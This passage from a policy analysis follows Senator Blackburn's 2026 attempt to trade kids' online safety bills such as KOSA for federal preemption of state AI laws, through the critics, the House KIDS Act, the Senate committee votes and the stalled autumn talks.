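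Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which supports the draft, expected House leaders to try to replace its substance with broad preemption and minimal child safety standards. He thought KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest. If he was right, combining everything in one law could delay the two bills that matter most to Blackburn.

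### Critics and supporters

The technology think tank ITIF made a similar point from the other side in *AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*, arguing that KOSA regulates online platforms generally and does not belong in an AI framework, where unrelated proposals hinder debate about the framework. That is a sound argument about drafting, but Blackburn's reason for combining the two is political. Supporters of preemption want Congress to pass it, and she can use that to get a vote on KOSA.

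ITIF also considered the duties of care vague. Like earlier critics of KOSA, it feared that services would remove helpful material, and it warned that smaller services might close if they faced two such duties without Section 230. Age checks would require every chatbot user to hand over personal data to use an ordinary tool.

Blackburn's main reply is that nearly every other industry must make its products safe by design. She compares social media with aeroplanes and coffee pots. The comparison is weakest for recommendation systems because, unlike those products, they select what users read.

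She also told Mitchell that "the court has spoken", citing verdicts against social media companies in New Mexico and Los Angeles. Those verdicts support her claim that product design can harm children, but they don't settle whether KOSA's duty of care would satisfy the First Amendment.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for limited government, preferred the White House framework. Its *Profile in Cowardice* (2026) accepted that the patchwork of state laws was a problem but called her solution "federal overreach". KOSA lists the harms platforms would have to prevent, so the group is wrong to call them "undefined harms". Its broader objection to overreach is stronger, because companies hoping for lighter regulation would face new audits, lawsuits and reporting duties.

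Nathan Leamer, who campaigns for AI innovation, dismissed the draft as the "name, image, and likeness" version of the White House framework, apparently meaning that it used Trump's name without following his policy. Blackburn answered that Trump had asked her to write it and that she was in frequent contact with him. Even so, her draft contradicts the administration's positions on copyright and developers' liability.

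Her supporters see the draft's breadth as an advantage. Maurine Molak, who lost her 16-year-old son David after online bullying and co-founded ParentsSOS, said that combining KOSA with AI safeguards would be a "game changer" for families (*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Blackburn's office). The record industry's trade association and the Nashville Songwriters Association International also endorsed the draft. So did Mike Davis and Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had both attacked her compromise with Cruz. Their endorsements suggest that they could accept a national framework with enough protections.

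The coalition might break up over a smaller deal. The music groups praised the protections for songwriters and artists, but Blackburn did not include those protections in the red lines she gave in April.

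## Has the trade of kids' safety for preemption worked, and what is said against it?

Blackburn's trade had not produced a law by early December 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA in August, but without preemption, which other senators were by then pursuing in a separate bill.

### The June 2026 talks

Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* made the talks public on 8 June 2026. The White House was offering to support technology bills that members of Congress wanted if they agreed to override some state AI laws. Blackburn's spokesperson said the senator was "spearheading" the negotiation. Her side would get the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements in exchange for preemption, which Congress had refused the White House twice in 2025.

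This package was much smaller than her March draft. Her spokesperson did not mention repealing Section 230, restricting AI training on copyrighted work, or the GUARD Act on chatbots, which she had called essential in April. The music industry did better than her April red lines had suggested, because the package again included the NO FAKES Act. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, noticed that the package covered children, creators and communities but not conservatives, the fourth of her "four Cs".

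Sources told Mitchell (2026, *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*) that the age verification part was the App Store Accountability Act. The act would make app stores check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

Blackburn and the White House both had reasons to make a deal. Axios judged that her support, which the White House had lacked before, would be key to passing preemption. She was running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan thought a legislative victory would help her campaign. An endorsement from Trump would also help, and he had not yet chosen between her and another member of Congress in the race.

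In the same weeks, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a different proposal that would have paused state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Neither Blackburn nor her office publicly attached a time limit to her package.

### What subject-matter preemption would override

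Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reported that the new package, like Blackburn's March draft, would use subject-matter preemption, which displaces only state AI laws on the topics the package covers. Blackburn's spokesperson said this was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

A state law that makes AI developers plan for catastrophic accidents would therefore survive, because nothing in the reported package deals with catastrophes. A rule requiring racial-bias audits of hiring software would also survive. But a state law that limits how a video app recommends clips to teenagers covers much of the same subject matter as KOSA, and one on cloned voices covers the same subject matter as the NO FAKES Act.

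The approach would thus spare most state AI laws but put at risk the two kinds that Blackburn had defended in 2025. Whether it would override them depends on whether states may exceed the federal standards. KOSA, as she and Blumenthal introduced it, has a clause that lets states protect children further. If the package kept that clause, stronger state laws would remain, but the White House would gain little from preemption on children's safety.

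In June, administration officials briefed child safety groups on five points, two of them about broader preemption. People familiar with the meeting told Mitchell that those two points covered state laws that conflict with KOSA or the app store bill, all state social media protections (such as age checks and parental consent), and state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and the administration had no position on the proposals.

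On that description, a state that requires a parent's consent before a 14-year-old opens a social media account would lose its law, even though the federal package would require consent only to download the app. Blackburn's office and the White House may have had different deals in mind. Later in June, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that factions inside the White House disagreed about how far preemption should go.

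### Would states lose the power to protect children?

Some child safety advocates withheld their endorsement until they could read the preemption text. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, who had backed the March draft, told Mitchell that preemption must be "scoped" to the protections the federal law provides and that his institute would oppose anything wider.

Cochrane's condition would rule out a general ban on state AI laws, but a federal law could still cover exactly the same subject as a state law and replace a strict rule with a lenient one. Advocates who wanted to keep the strict rule would also need the federal law to set only a minimum standard that states could exceed.

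Another advocate, who had worked on KOSA, was alarmed by reports that Meta had dropped its opposition. Meta reportedly liked the preemption and the app store bill, which could shift some liability for children's safety to Apple and Google. The advocate feared that a KOSA acceptable to Meta would be one "that I wouldn't want". Meta's change of position suggests that it expected to benefit from the preemption, which is hard to reconcile with a federal law that only sets a minimum and lets states go further. It doesn't show that anyone had weakened KOSA, since a company might accept the same duty of care in return for relief elsewhere.

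Blackburn replied that she had limited preemption to matters covered by the child safety bills. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks could check whether that limit would hold. The advocates had good reason to wait, because they had seen in 2025 how a few words about "undue or disproportionate burden" could undermine a list of exemptions.

### Does bundling endanger every part?

ITIF had already objected to putting KOSA in the March draft. It now argued that tying preemption to KOSA, the app store bill and the NO FAKES Act could "sabotage" the debate on all of them. Ash Johnson, its senior policy manager, wanted Congress to pass preemption by itself and keep working on the other bills, all of which she considered flawed.

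Johnson's advice has a poor record on preemption. Republican leaders tried to pass it without KOSA in the 2025 budget bill and failed. A senator who wants preemption has an obvious reason to offer kids' safety protections in exchange for Blackburn's support.

The argument is stronger for KOSA. The package gave the bill new opponents, including advocates who wanted its duty of care but would not give up state laws to get it. Axios reported in late June that this was one reason the talks were proving difficult. But separating KOSA from preemption would not solve its older problem in the House, which never voted on the bill after the Senate passed it in 2024 with no AI preemption attached. Blackburn needed a way to move House leaders, and pressure from a Republican White House was a plausible one.

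Some supporters wanted to add more. A source told Mitchell that including the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography sites to verify ages, could help win over members. In August the Senate Commerce Committee split 15 to 13 along party lines on that bill, so adding it would probably have lost Democratic votes.

### Would the trade carry an unconstitutional law?

Free-speech critics objected to the trade because they objected to KOSA. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *A last-ditch effort to enact online censorship* (2026), David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argued that Blackburn was logrolling, or trading votes, to win over legislators who would never support KOSA on its merits. He called the bill too unpopular to pass alone. That is hard to believe of the Senate, where about three-quarters of the members co-sponsor it, but it fairly describes KOSA's trouble with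 House leaders. Speaker Mike Johnson had questioned whether the bill might lead to government censorship of conservative voices.

McGarry also warned Republicans that a future Democratic administration would enforce the duty of care according to its own ideas of harm. Markey has the same fear about Trump's FTC. Critics in both parties evidently doubt that KOSA's ban on viewpoint-based enforcement would restrain an agency run by their opponents.

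The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also criticized the rest of the package. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, Loesel (2026) pointed out that the app store bill treats all apps alike regardless of risk, so adults would have to prove their age even to download a weather app or a Bible. He expected the NO FAKES Act to encourage platforms to delete satire before reviewing it. In return, he wrote, the administration would get a "narrow, still undefined preemption", and he advised it to reject the deal.

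Loesel thought the preemption was too narrow to justify accepting the bills, while the child safety groups feared it would be too broad. A text that satisfied one side would tend to confirm the other's objection, which helps explain why the negotiators struggled to finish one.

Blackburn could answer that courts, rather than think tanks, will decide whether KOSA is constitutional. But if a court blocked the duty of care after the package became law, the preemption clauses might remain in force. States would then have given up some of their own laws for a federal protection that nobody could enforce. Congress could prevent this with a clause ending preemption if the duty is blocked, but no one involved in the talks has publicly proposed one.

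### The House passes a different KOSA

While Blackburn negotiated, the House worked on its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which contained a version of KOSA without the duty of care. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the package in March 2026 on a party-line vote.

A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general, including those of the District of Columbia and the Northern Mariana Islands, opposed the committee's version in a letter that the office of the Tennessee Attorney General (2026) announced on 26 May. Tennessee sponsored the letter with Connecticut, Hawaii and Ohio. The attorneys general warned that the bill would broadly override state laws on social media harms, obscenity, gaming platforms and AI chatbots. They endorsed the Senate's KOSA because it had a duty of care and preserved stronger state protections. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan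 Skrmetti, said the House bill would "hand Big Tech a shield instead of setting a standard".

House leaders then addressed much of the objection about preemption. In late June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a new text that let states pass stricter laws. Pallone called it "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could even enact their own duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). On 29 June the House passed this version by 267 votes to 117 under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, a threshold it cleared by 11 votes.

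The duty of care was still missing. Platforms would instead have to maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The list covers physical threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception, but not eating disorders, depression, anxiety or compulsive use.

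If an app sends push alerts to 14-year-olds through the night, the Senate bill would make the company responsible for reducing the harm. The House bill would require the company to offer controls that can limit such features, but those controls wouldn't help families who never find them.

Blackburn and Blumenthal called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) from Blackburn's office. They said that removing the duty would preserve the status quo and that they would not "greenlight hollow reforms". Blumenthal had already called the revised text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

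Cantwell charged that social media companies could use the House bill to get lawsuits thrown out, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Pallone's assurance about state laws addresses only part of this concern, because a company sued for negligence could still argue that it had met the federal standard by adopting reasonable policies. A judge or jury might find that persuasive even if the bill did not bar the lawsuit.

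Fifteen children's and medical groups endorsed the House bill, citing its safety and data protections. NetChoice, a technology trade group, preferred it to the Senate bill but thought both would fail under the First Amendment.

The June version of the KIDS Act addresses Blackburn's original complaint, that Congress should not restrict the states while offering nothing in return, fairly well. It creates some federal protections and lets states exceed them. Her remaining objection is that children would depend on their own state for a duty of care, and many states might never pass one. That is a good reason to want the Senate bill, but it has less to do with preemption than her 2025 demand did.

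### KOSA advances alone

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote, with changes Blackburn had written. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) described the vote as unanimous. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version.

No AI preemption bill advanced with KOSA. The official list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* shows three other children's bills approved that day, on chatbot privacy, parental control of chatbots and AI toys. KOSA itself probably didn't contain AI preemption either. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew a proposal to make platforms report how much mental health advertising they carry,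 because committee leaders wanted a clean bill. Leaders who didn't want so small an addition are unlikely to have accepted one that overrode state AI laws.

The committee's approval also showed that Cruz was willing to move Blackburn's bill despite their broken deal. He said he would next seek a full Senate vote and keep negotiating with the House. According to a Politico Pro headline from that day, listed by Whiteboard Advisors (2026), he expected the bills to reach the Senate floor in September.

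### Autumn 2026

When senators returned in September, their main AI negotiation concerned catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Thune and Cruz were working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would require developers of these models to guard against catastrophes and submit to federal oversight (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

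This threatened Blackburn's bargaining position. Supporters of preemption had needed her because she could block it, and she had asked for KOSA in return. The new bill instead offered Democrats protection against dangerous AI. If enough of them supported it, Congress could override state laws without passing KOSA.

But the new talks stalled too. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Two weeks later, Cruz said in an interview that the negotiators had no bipartisan agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

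Blackburn's own package seems to have got no further than negotiation, and there is no clear evidence that she introduced it as a bill. Mitchell wrote on 17 June that Blackburn would introduce it "soon", and Roll Call still described it on 29 June as something she was working on with the White House.

KOSA's progress after August is also doubtful. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), published on 17 November, describes the online safety measures that senators hoped to pass before the end of the year. A proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill, from Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that had promoted or facilitated it. The article mentions neither KOSA nor AI preemption. Mollenkamp would have had good reason to mention a Senate vote on KOSA or its addition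 to the defence bill, so probably neither had happened by then. Negotiators could still have added KOSA or preemption to the final text in December.

The November election shortened the time left for a deal. Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee and will leave the Senate in January, four years before her term ends. Democrats won both chambers, so they have little reason to concede preemption in December when they can write their own AI bill in the new year. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then, including KOSA, will have to start again.
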